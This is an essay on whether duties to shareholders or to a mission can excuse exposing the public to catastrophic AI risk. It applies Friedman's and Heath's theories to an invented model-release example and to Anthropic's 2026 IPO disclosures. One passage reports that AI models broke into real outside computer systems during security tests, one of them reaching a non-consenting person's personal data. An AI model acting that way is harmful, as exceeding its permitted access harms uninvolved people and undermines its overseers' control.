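# Duties to shareholders and missions versus duties to the endangered public

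## Investors, the mission and the endangered public: three claims on one company

A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) typically takes money from investors, publishes a mission to benefit humanity, and sells a technology that its own executives think could cause a catastrophe. Each of these facts gives somebody a claim on how the company behaves. Investors expect a return. The people named in the mission, usually everyone, expect to benefit. Anyone an accident could harm wants the company to prevent it. The subject here is whether a duty to investors, or to a mission, can excuse exposing the public to serious danger, and which duty should give way when they conflict.

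### Companies, fiduciary duties and externalities

A company is an organisation that the law treats as a person, so it can own buildings, sign contracts, borrow money and face lawsuits. Its shareholders are the people and funds that put in money in return for shares, or bought shares from someone who did. Their shares entitle them to part of whatever remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. Most shares also carry a vote, but shareholders rarely run the company themselves. They elect a board of directors, which has final authority over the company and appoints a chief executive to manage it from day to day.

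Directors therefore control other people's money, so the law imposes a fiduciary duty on them, which is a duty to act loyally and carefully for someone whose affairs one has been trusted to manage. Trustees owe such a duty to the beneficiaries of a trust, and lawyers owe one to their clients. Loyalty forbids, for instance, steering a contract to a relative's firm at an inflated price. Care means reading the papers and asking questions before voting. A director who is loyal and careful but still loses money has not broken the duty. Corporate law is unsettled on how hard the duty obliges a board to pursue profit, but it is clear enough that the duty is owed to people who have handed something over in trust.

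A company affects many people who have given it nothing. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. Suppose a fraudster pays $20 for a month's access to an AI model and uses it to empty a stranger's bank account. The developer and the fraudster both get what they wanted from the sale, but the price does not include the stranger's loss. Externalities can also be good. If a software firm uses the same model to find and fix a security flaw, people who never paid for the model are safer. Even without malice, a company that looks only at its own accounts will tend to do too much of whatever has bad externalities and too little of whatever has good ones.

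### Who has a claim

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a convenient case because it has just put all three claims in writing. In November 2026 it sold shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO). It priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

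The investors' claim deserves weight even when the sums are this large. Some of the money probably belongs to people saving for retirement through a fund, and the company wrote the terms on which it accepted all of it. Managers who took the money and then ignored the people who supplied it would wrong them in an ordinary way.

The mission gives a much bigger group a claim on the company. In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), law professor Maroussia Lévesque shows that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all name humanity as the beneficiary. OpenAI's charter even says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Fiduciary duty is a legal term, but humanity never entrusted its affairs to OpenAI and has no obvious way to sue.

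Anthropic's mission is part of its legal form as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally required to balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and a stated public benefit. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public, lists these three interests without ranking them. The stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

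The people the company might hurt also have a claim on it, and a small case has already occurred. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models broke into real outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. In one incident, however, the model reached the personal information of an individual who had not bought shares and, as far as anyone has reported, had not agreed to the test.

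On a large enough scale, the endangered public and the beneficiaries of the mission are the same people, but their two claims should be kept separate. A company can satisfy the claim to be benefited on balance, by doing more good than harm across billions of people, but each person has their own claim not to be endangered. Someone who dies in an accident gets nothing from the good the company did for others, and may never have wanted to accept that risk in exchange for the benefits. One person can also hold all three claims. A nurse whose pension fund owns Anthropic shares, for example, is an investor, a beneficiary and a potential victim.

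Investors also get a warning, because US law requires a company selling shares to describe the risks to the buyer's money. Anyone who dislikes those risks can decline to buy. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. The filing from SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors. No law entitles the rest of the public to such a document. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposed a second prospectus on the risks to everybody else. That prospectus would inform people, but unlike investors, they could not opt out of the risks.

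### What the developers say about the danger

Anthropic itself told prospective shareholders in an October 2026 filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run such systems without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. As Mills reported, the company also conceded that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and put in place the matching safety measures. A week later it amended the filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found a new passage saying that Anthropic might "imminently" reach the point its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

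A prospectus's list of risks does not show how likely the managers think them, because lawyers draft risk factors defensively. A company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue if the danger comes true. Anthropic also has a commercial reason for candour. Ortutay observed that the enormous risk, together with the enormous potential, is in some ways its main selling point, because the company courts business customers by stressing safety. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the full text and thought that the company had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly in an effort to sound like a normal business.

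Statements made outside the prospectus are better evidence, because they weren't made at the request of securities lawyers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His estimate covers AI as a whole, not one company or product, and there is no accepted method for making it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading developers are "gambling with our lives".

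OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has been less explicit about the danger this year, but its conduct suggests a similar concern. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns about safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Altman did not name a specific catastrophe or give a probability, and he postponed a share sale rather than the release of a model. For a plain statement of the danger, one has to go back to May 2023, when Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

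By mid-2026 both companies had published papers calling for a global slowdown in the most advanced AI work, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In the same two weeks, both released new flagship models and filed to go public. Amodei later urged AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, the head of the rival developer xAI, backed the call, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

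One can read this as hypocrisy or as the position of someone who would stop if the others did. Lévesque leans to the harsher view, concluding that the companies resolve such tensions in favour of their financial interest. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is willing to sacrifice more for safety than its prospectus suggests, though not to slow down alone. On either reading, the people in charge believe the danger is real and are under heavy pressure to go on.

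### The release example

The following case, called the release example, provides one decision to which every view can be applied. The case and its numbers are invented.

A company has finished a new AI model. It can release the model now or test it for six more months. Releasing now earns the company $10 billion more in profit but adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people.

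Rijo gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $17.0 billion and its operating profit in the second quarter as $974 million, so $10 billion would be a great deal of profit even for a company of that size. The probability is low compared with Amodei's estimate, and a million deaths is far short of the end of humanity.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths has what economists call an expected harm of 1,000 deaths, although 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies. To compare deaths with dollars, US government agencies use the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a cut in risk that prevents, on average, one death among them over the next year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one "statistical" life. The EPA stresses that this is not what anyone would pay to prevent the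 certain death of a particular person.

The current figure is higher. DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), from the US Department of Transportation, gives $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, a number the department reached by applying changes in prices and real incomes to a method it adopted in 2013. The Department of Health and Human Services uses $14.1 million, as Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, notes. The sum for the release example is then:

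0.001 × 1,000,000 deaths × $14.2 million = $14.2 billion

The expected harm exceeds the extra profit by $4.2 billion, so a government analyst comparing the two would tell the company to keep testing.

For shareholders, however, release still looks like a good bet. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its IPO, and the accident would wipe it out, a 1-in-1,000 chance of the accident is an expected loss of $1.5 billion. Subtracting that from $10 billion of profit leaves an expected gain of $8.5 billion. Limited liability means shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, whereas a million deaths at the official value come to $14.2 trillion, so most of the harm is an externality. Yet the profit is small for any one shareholder, roughly 55 cents on an $83 share.

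The government analyst's answer is also fragile, because it reverses if the added chance of an accident is below about 1 in 1,400. At 1 in 2,000, the expected harm is $7.1 billion, and release comes out ahead. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented accident that finely, and the people best placed to estimate it work for the company that stands to gain $10 billion. Even a precise estimate would leave out how the risk is spread. If the million victims could be anyone on Earth, each person's added risk is about 1 in 8 million, which the official method would price at less than two dollars. If they are the whole population of one city, each of them runs a 1-in-1,000 risk. The total is $14.2 billion in both cases, but many people would think it worse to do this to the city, and some would say that the company may not do it to either group for money, whatever the total.

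The example deliberately leaves out that customers might gain a lot from having the model six months earlier, and that a less careful rival might release something similar in the meantime, in which case waiting would protect nobody. Both points matter most to the mission, which a board that wants to benefit humanity could cite for releasing now or for waiting.

### Law, morality and who decides

People who disagree about the release example are often answering different questions. One is what the law requires, including whether shareholders could sue the directors for giving up $10 billion and whether the families of the dead could sue them for keeping it. The answers depend on statutes and court decisions, which vary from place to place.

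A decision can be lawful and still morally wrong. Legislators write rules slowly, so a company working on a technology with few rules may put a million people at risk without breaking any of them. The law can also penalise directors for a sacrifice they were right to make.

Another question is who should decide. The candidates include the chief executive, the board, the shareholders by a vote, a government agency and, in some form, the people at risk. Anthropic has given a trust with no financial stake the power to elect most of its directors, which takes part of the decision away from investors but doesn't give it to the public. Someone could think six more months of testing is plainly the right choice and still object to a dozen directors making it in private, because they could have chosen the other way and the million people at risk would have had no say in that either.

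## The case for putting shareholders first

Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders, within certain limits. Milton Friedman, the economist most closely associated with this view, thought that executives should not make public policy with company money. He left the protection of outsiders mostly to voters and their governments. When no law covers a danger, what his view requires of executives depends almost entirely on how one interprets the limits he set.

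### Spending other people's money

In *A Friedman doctrine*, a *New York Times* essay, Friedman (1970) argued that because a chief executive is an employee of the company's owners, he should run the company as they wish. He wrote that this generally means making as much money as possible "while conforming to the basic rules of the society", including both law and ethical custom.

Owners can want something other than money. People who set up a hospital or a school want it to provide a service, and its manager owes them that service instead of a profit. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) build on this point and argue that managers should also follow their investors' ethical preferences.

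Friedman did not object to executives acting on their consciences at their own expense. They can give away their salaries, refuse to work for a particular company, or quit. By this standard, the Anthropic researcher who resigned over the danger did nothing wrong, but a chief executive who stays and spends the company's profits on addressing the same danger has to say who authorised it.

Suppose an executive cuts pollution by more than the law requires and by more than is good for the company. Shareholders pay for it through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Friedman argued that the executive is in effect taxing them. In a democracy, a legislature sets taxes, an administration collects them and courts settle disputes, but the executive does all three jobs without being elected. In the release example, waiting six months costs the shareholders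 $10 billion. Friedman would say the directors have no right to impose that cost unless the law requires the wait or it is good for the company.

He also doubted that executives would do it well. Someone who is good at making steel has no special knowledge of how to stop inflation, or of how much his own firm should sacrifice to help stop it. Roberts, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, adds that executives with permission to serve the public have more room to pursue their own goals, because they answer to nobody in particular for the results. This worry applies with some force to AI, where a few executives justify decisions that also enlarge their own companies by citing the good of humanity.

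The doubt about knowledge is weaker for AI. In the release example, the developer is asked only to finish testing its own product, not to fix inflation, and it probably understands that product's dangers better than any regulator does. Even so, how much testing is worth $10 billion is a judgement about other people's lives and money, and technical knowledge doesn't settle it.

### One measure of success

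Friedman's argument depends on what managers owe to shareholders, while Michael Jensen, a financial economist, defended a similar rule as best for everybody. *Corporations, Profit Maximization and the Personal Sphere* (Hussain 2012) explains the reasoning. A firm buys materials, labour and machines, and sells what it makes from them. If people pay more for the product than they would have paid for its inputs, the firm has turned things they valued less into things they value more, and its profit measures the improvement. An economy in which every firm maximises its long-run market value (the value of its shares, debt and other financial claims) therefore gets the most out of its resources, provided there are no monopolies or externalities.

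Jensen (2002), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, also argued that a company with many aims has no test of success. Managers who must serve customers, workers, investors and the local community can't make a principled choice between them without knowing how much of one group's interests to give up for another's. He made the same objection to scorecards that track two dozen measures without combining them into one score. He thought managers should still look after employees and customers, but should decide conflicts between interests on the basis of long-run value.

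Anthropic's directors are in roughly the position Jensen warned about, since they must balance three interests that the company's prospectus doesn't rank. They could justify releasing a risky model by pointing to the investors and the benefits, or holding it back by pointing to the people at risk, so it would be hard for anyone outside the company to show that they had failed.

However, Jensen's single score counts harm to the public only insofar as it lowers the company's value. For the $1.5 trillion company in the release example, releasing early raises expected value as long as the added chance of the accident is below 1 in 150. At that chance, the expected toll is about 6,700 deaths, or $95 billion at the official US value of a statistical life. A government analyst using that value would reject the release at any chance above about 1 in 1,400. If the chance is between 1 in 1,400 and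 1 in 150, a manager who follows Jensen's score releases the model and counts it as a success.

Jensen assumed away externalities when he linked profit to welfare, so this case falls outside his proof but doesn't refute it. The philosopher Joseph Heath has since used the same assumption to argue that managers have a duty not to profit from market failures. Jensen's argument for a single test of success also leaves room for a fixed limit. A rule that no release may add more than a stated chance of mass death still leaves managers with one thing to maximise.

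### Neighborhood effects and whose job they are

Friedman (1962) recognized in *Capitalism and Freedom* that markets can hurt bystanders. He used the term "neighborhood effects" for externalities where it isn't feasible to charge or compensate the people affected. His example was a man who pollutes a stream and so forces everyone downstream to exchange good water for bad. They might have agreed to the exchange at some price, but he didn't need their consent, and individually they can't avoid it or make him pay.

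He gave government the job of correcting such harms by setting and enforcing the rules under which companies compete. He said "the rest of us" are responsible for building a framework of law in which people who pursue their own interest also serve the public's. A defender of shareholder primacy can therefore consistently support strict laws on dangerous AI.

But Friedman also distrusted government. He wanted to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of every proposed intervention, always counting the threat to freedom as a drawback. The case in his book that most resembles a dangerous AI model is an incompetent doctor who starts an epidemic. Friedman thought harm to the patient alone was a matter between patient and doctor, but an epidemic hurts third parties, and he admitted that this argument for licensing doctors had some appeal. He still opposed licensing, partly because the profession would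 use it to keep competitors out.

Economists now discuss AI in the same terms. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the costs that AI firms don't bear, and notes that a firm can profit from releasing a powerful model that malicious people will also use. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents a model in which AI agents divert capacity from useful work. In the model, the total diverted across all firms affects the chance of a loss that falls on everyone, so no firm has much reason to worry about its own contribution.

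Friedman's division of labour is harder to defend for a catastrophe than for the polluted stream, for two reasons. Pollution builds up where people can see it, so voters have years to get angry and press for a law, but an AI accident that kills a million people could happen before any smaller one had led a legislature to act. And legislators who want to act in advance need forecasts, which come largely from the companies they would be regulating.

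### The limits, applied to a danger no law covers

Even if no statute or regulator requires the six extra months of testing, general law still applies. The families of the dead could sue for negligence, and in some places prosecutors could bring charges for recklessness. But because of limited liability, shareholders would bear only about a tenth of the damage even if every claim succeeded.

Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to leave to slow political processes. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get undemocratically what they couldn't get democratically. That is a good answer when a legislature has debated a testing rule and voted it down, but a poor one when legislators have never considered the danger, because then their silence isn't a decision to allow it. Many of the people at risk also live in countries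 whose voters have no say over the company.

Friedman's requirement of "open and free competition" does little to protect bystanders, because a company can meet it while rushing out a dangerous model to beat its rivals. The requirement may even obstruct one remedy, an agreement among AI developers to slow down together, which Amodei's appeal seems to invite. Friedman praised antitrust law for discouraging firms from colluding to restrict output, and such an agreement would restrict output too. He had price-fixing cartels in mind, but his formula makes no exception for safety agreements.

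The ban on deception and fraud has more force. A developer that believes its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing mass death and advertises it as safe is deceiving its customers. But it could comply by publishing the number and releasing the model anyway. Friedman treated fraud as a breach of contract, so the ban mainly protects people who deal with the company and can stop once they know the facts. Someone in another country who has never used the model would be warned of the risk but couldn't refuse it.

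That leaves ethical custom, which Friedman never defined. Most societies condemn people who put strangers in serious danger for their own gain, even if nobody is hurt. Drunk driving is condemned this way, although the chance of a death on any one trip is far below 1 in 1,000. Societies do accept carmakers, who know that people will die in the cars they sell, but cars have large benefits that most of the public shares, and governments have regulated them for decades. Early release looks more like drunk driving, because the company could avoid the extra risk by waiting six months and the gain counted in the example is its own profit.

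Friedman wrote of the basic rules of "the society", which weakens a possible defense of the release, that it followed the AI industry's custom of releasing products. If an industry's habits counted, any group of companies could loosen the limit by misbehaving together.

### When companies help to write the rules

Friedman's plan depends on the public being able to make the rules, and he explained better than most why it often can't. Barbers care a great deal about the regulation of barbering, while their customers hardly think about it, so barbers get the laws they want. The same imbalance exists in the release example. One company stands to gain $10 billion, while the added risk to anyone else is valued at less than two dollars by the official method, which is too little to make anyone travel to the capital to testify.

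Suppose a legislature is considering a law to require the six months of testing, and the company can defeat it by spending $50 million on lobbying. The return would be 200 to 1. Lobbying is legal, and it deceives nobody if the company tells the truth. Friedman would probably have disliked it. *The Intellectual History of Milton Friedman's Criticism of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Smith, 2024) draws on his letters and finds a lifelong suspicion of businesses that seek political favours. Near the end of his life, Friedman said that it is in the business community's own interest "to get government on its side".

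Friedman's dislike of such lobbying doesn't amount to forbidding it. In the 1970 essay he conceded that he couldn't consistently ask executives to give up hypocritical talk about social responsibility, since that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. By the same reasoning, it seems he couldn't ask them not to lobby against a safety bill. His general remedy for special interests was a strong presumption against government intervention, which makes sense for tariffs and barbers' licences but would also help to block the testing law.

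A company can fairly tell legislators what a rule would cost, and it may have information they need. But if it helps defeat the rule, it can't cite the rule's absence as evidence that the public accepted the risk. Lobbying for regulation also has dangers, because a large developer might welcome licences that small rivals can't afford. Friedman thought this had happened in medicine.

### Criticisms of the essay, and replies

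One standard criticism is that shareholders don't own the company, and Hussain notes that many scholars of corporate law reject the idea that anyone does. A defender can instead argue that managers took investors' money on the understanding that they would try to make more of it. The duty then depends on what investors were told. Anthropic sold its shares as a public benefit corporation, so its investors agreed that it would sometimes put other interests ahead of profit. Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money is therefore much weaker in its case.

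Hussain is arguing against Jensen. He imagines Beta Lending, a small bank whose managers, shareholders and employees all agree to accept a lower profit in order to help more minority families buy homes. Few people would say the bank has done anything wrong, but Jensen's argument implies that it has, because it no longer maximises value. Hussain concludes that morality leaves people some room to pursue their own projects even when these aren't the best thing for society. Jensen could reply that the world would be poorer if every firm acted like Beta Lending. That may be true without making the bank's choice wrong. Hussain's example supports investors who choose to give up their own profits for safety, but not investors who want to keep their profits and put strangers at risk, since the strangers haven't agreed to the risk.

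Other critics deny that companies may wait for the law. *AI and Shared Prosperity* (2021) argues that companies have a moral responsibility to cut their emissions even without a carbon tax, and compares the harm AI does to workers with such pollution. Friedman would again ask how much sacrifice is enough and who decides. That question is hard to answer for lost jobs, since almost every labour-saving product causes some, but it is easier when the harm is an accident that kills a million people and the sacrifice is a six-month delay.

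Elrick and Thies (2018), in *The Social Responsibility of Business*, complain that critics quote the headline of Friedman's essay and leave out the limits he set on pursuing profit. Their search of academic websites found 4,980 results for the headline and 416 for the words about staying within the rules and avoiding deception or fraud. They read the essay mainly as an attack on self-important managers. An article in ProMarket, an online economics magazine, accuses Friedman himself of the same omission. In its example, a firm could make $1 billion by ignoring both law and ethical custom, $800 million by obeying only the law, or $600 million by respecting both. By the formula in Friedman's essay, the executive should choose the $600 million, yet Friedman drew his conclusions as if only profit mattered.

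### Two readings of the release example

On one reading, Friedman's doctrine permits the company to release the model. The 1962 version requires open competition without deception or fraud but does not mention ethical custom, and the company can satisfy it by being frank about the risk. One of his own examples of improper spending in 1970 was a company that reduces pollution by more than the law requires. Six months of voluntary testing at a cost of $10 billion looks like another example. On this reading, the public's remedy is to pass a law, and until it does, the executive should not act as though one existed.

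The tax argument can also be used against putting shareholders first. If taking $10 billion from shareholders without their consent is taxation without representation, then so is imposing $14.2 billion of expected harm on people who have no vote in the company. ProMarket similarly argues that if it is wrong to steal from shareholders, it is also wrong to steal on their behalf. Friedman's own ideal was a market in which nobody can coerce anybody else, and he described the polluter as forcing an exchange on his neighbours. Opponents of regulation can hold this view too. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, in *For a New Liberty*, called air pollution that injures people aggression "pure and simple", on a level with arson. The pollution example in Friedman's 1970 essay is also weaker evidence against this view than it seems, since he was describing a company that spends money to improve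 the environment, not one that declines to poison a city.

In *My Correspondence with Milton Friedman about the Social Responsibilities of Business*, Carson (2018) recalls sending Friedman a draft paper in 1992 arguing that his two statements of the doctrine would lead to different decisions. Friedman conceded that the statements were inconsistent and chose a modified form of the 1962 version, which had originally left out ethical custom. Yet he also wrote that executives "might have duties to the general public which sometimes outweigh" their duties to shareholders. Carson thinks this admission causes major problems for the theory, because it allows the kind of judgement that Friedman wanted to keep out of the boardroom.

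The admission is hard to avoid, though, since few shareholders would want to publicly defend a theory that required an executive to accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths because no legislator had thought to forbid it. If any duty to the public outweighs the duty to shareholders, the duty not to cause mass death is the obvious candidate, so the reading that forbids the release is the better one. That reading gives much less guidance if the added chance is 1 in 10 million. There is no settled custom about risks that small, so Friedman's question about who decides arises again.

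## The market failures approach to business ethics

Friedman told executives to respect ethical custom but never explained what it contained or why it should bind them. Joseph Heath, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, starts with why ethics should bind them. He argues that society lets companies seek profit because competition between them makes other people better off, so a company should not make money in ways that defeat this purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* traces the idea to Christopher McMahon in 1981. Heath has developed it furthest, and his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) tries to derive business ethics from the efficiency of markets rather than from everyday morality. Philosophers call the theory the market failures approach, and the philosopher Jason Brennan thinks it may be the only good general theory of business ethics.

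### What competition is for

Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), points out that competition makes people behave in ways that would be antisocial elsewhere. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If one cuts its price, the other has to follow, and both earn less. If each owner had asked how they would like being undercut, neither would have cut its price, and drivers would still be paying more. Much of everyday morality exists to stop people from harming one another in this way. Society deliberately allows it between competing sellers, because drivers get cheaper petrol and everyone else gets a price that reflects how scarce petrol is.

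Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu turned this idea into a theorem in 1954. If markets are perfectly competitive and everyone pursues their own interest, the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. But the proof depends on conditions that no real economy meets. Every cost must have a price, buyers must know what they are buying, and no seller can be powerful enough to set the price. When one of these conditions fails, economists call the result a market failure, and the theorem no longer shows that a company's profit is aligned with anyone else's welfare.

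Heath concludes that managers should behave as though the conditions for a perfect market held. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something would have profited in a perfect market too, so it may keep the money. A company that saves money by dumping waste in a river profits only because it doesn't pay for the pollution. Heath also gives the example of Hungary in 1994, where competition drove honest paprika makers to copy dishonest ones by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead, to improve the spice's colour. The practice was so widespread that officials had to order all the paprika in the country off the shelves.

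On this view, managers still work for the shareholders. Their duties to customers, rivals and neighbours limit how they may compete, but don't oblige them to advance those people's interests. Rauterberg (2016), in *The Corporation's Place in Society*, reads Heath as telling managers to maximise shareholders' wealth only where that serves social efficiency. Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, finds these limits much more convincing than Friedman's because Heath can give a reason for each, and calls Friedman's "unsatisfyingly ad-hoc".

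### The rules

Heath's 2007 paper lists five rules, and each has an obvious use in AI:

1. Do not exploit market failures. The main ones are externalities, hidden information and market power. Heath counts threats to other people's safety among the costs that a firm can push onto outsiders.
2. Do not cheat. A company should obey a safety regulation even if the fine is smaller than the profit from breaking it.
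3. Do not game the rules. EU law presumes that an AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain. A developer that trained an equally capable model with slightly fewer calculations, just to avoid the extra duties, would be gaming that rule.
4. Take the high road. A rival's misconduct does not entitle a company to copy it.
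5. Do not oppose new rules that are meant to correct a market failure.

Heath has since revised the list. Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath's Ethics for Capitalists*, report that his 2023 book has four obligations: to use market power with restraint, to avoid or at least minimise harmful externalities, not to create or exploit hidden information, and not to make contracts costlier to write and enforce. The book also applies them to everyone who takes part in a market, which would include an AI company's investors.

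The rule on hidden information goes further than Friedman's ban on deception and fraud. Heath's example is food labelled "now fat free" that never had any fat in it. The label is true, but it works only on customers who know less than the seller. By the same standard, an AI company that knew of a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and kept quiet about it would be doing wrong even if it told no lies.

### Limited liability and the release example

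Because of limited liability, the share of the harm that shareholders bear in the release example depends on the company's size. Suppose the company is worth $500 billion, a third of Anthropic's value at its IPO, and that after the accident all of it goes to the families of the dead. Releasing the model now has these expected results:

Shareholders: $10 billion − (0.001 × $500 billion) = +$9.5 billion

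People at risk: (0.001 × $500 billion) − $14.2 billion = −$13.7 billion

Everyone together: −$4.2 billion

These sums, like the earlier ones, leave out customers' gains.

The less a company is worth, the more its shareholders' interests differ from everyone else's. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, release is no longer profitable on average once the chance of the accident reaches 1 in 150. For one worth $500 billion, the threshold is 1 in 50, where the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. A company worth only $10 billion, if it could earn the same profit, would gain on average unless the accident were certain. A reckless start-up is therefore more dangerous than a reckless large company, even if their managers are equally greedy.

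Heath's first rule requires the company to keep testing, whether or not a law does. In a perfect market, the company would have to pay people to accept the risk. At the official value of a statistical life, this would cost $14.2 billion, more than the $10 billion the company would earn from the early release. The early release is profitable only because the company doesn't have to compensate the people it puts at risk.

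### Why courts and insurers do not close the gap

Courts are supposed to make companies pay afterwards for the harm they negligently cause. In the United States a company can be negligent even if it followed standard industry practice. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost, so not having one breached the duty of care. A judge who compared $10 billion of forgone profit with $14.2 billion of expected harm would probably find against the AI company as well.

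Even if the families won every case, $500 billion shared among a million deaths would come to $500,000 each, about 3.5% of the official value. The prospect of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the point of bankruptcy, and in the release example nearly all the harm lies beyond that point.

Insurance could in principle do better, because the company would pay before the accident. If the law required full cover, a fair premium would be at least $14.2 billion, and the company would rather wait six months than pay it. But no insurer could honour such a policy, because the full damage is $14.2 trillion, nearly half of annual US output. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate". Insurers also have limited liability, so one worth $100 billion could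 promise to pay $14.2 trillion while risking only $100 billion, and might therefore sell the policy far too cheaply.

Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can buy. Victims get some money quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage itself. They still see the Act as a model for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers' safety practices and a cap on liability would encourage developers to sign up. They also want developers to remain responsible when other people misuse their models, as nuclear operators are if their security was inadequate. The EU proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have defined the duty of care for AI, but abandoned it in early 2025.

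A cap on damages would weaken the deterrent in the release example. If the cap were $50 billion, and damages were the shareholders' only loss, their expected loss would fall from $500 million to $50 million. Certification would have to compensate by stopping the release, for example by refusing a certificate until the six months of testing were over. For harms this large, damages are a weak deterrent, and most of the protection has to come from rules that apply beforehand.

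### Lobbying against the rules

A company can lobby to prevent such rules. Friedman could not consistently tell an executive not to spend $50 million to defeat a testing law, but Heath can. He calls such lobbying "doubly unethical", because the company first profits from a market failure and then pays to preserve it. His examples include the oil industry's fight against the ban on leaded petrol and American carmakers' campaigns against compulsory seat belts and catalytic converters. Another of his rules, against seeking tariffs and other protection, covers the opposite abuse, lobbying for rules that shut out small rivals.

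The rule on lobbying is worded too strictly, though. It covers any proposal meant to correct a market failure, even a bill that requires useless tests, and a company should be able to tell legislators that the tests are useless. One fair check is whether the company would support another bill that reduced the risk as much, since a company that opposes every such bill is trying to keep the market failure uncorrected.

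*Moving Beyond Market Failure* raises a more theoretical objection. Heath treats rent-seeking, which is using politics to get money that a company couldn't earn in the market, as another source of market failure, but the paper classes it as a failure of government. This challenges how Heath derives the rule, since a theory of market efficiency may offer little basis for rules about keeping legislatures honest. The objection doesn't give the company a defence, because the million people are in the same danger whichever institution failed.

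### Does efficiency explain what is wrong with killing?

Suppose customers would gain $5 billion from having the model six months early. The total benefit is then $15 billion, which exceeds the $14.2 billion of expected harm, so release becomes efficient even though the expected number of deaths hasn't changed. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue 2024) makes a similar point about a polluted river, where the efficient amount of toxic waste may be greater than zero, depending on how much the people downstream value cheaper goods. If efficiency is all that matters, the only thing wrong with the original release is that its expected harm exceeds its benefits by $4.2 billion, which seems a poor explanation of the wrong done to the people it kills.

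Heath could answer that the release is still not a Pareto improvement, because it makes its victims worse off. But almost everything a large company does, including cutting prices, also makes someone worse off, so the Pareto standard would rule out ordinary business. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, argues that Heath slides from the Pareto standard to the looser Kaldor-Hicks standard, which counts a change as efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. That standard permits killing people if the benefits are large enough.

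Mejia and Mass find the same weakness in Heath's account of lying. He holds that a salesperson may lie unless lies damage trust so badly that people stop buying. They reply that customers do not forgive a lie just because the market survived it. The lie wrongs the customer, but Heath's theory locates the wrong in damage to the market.

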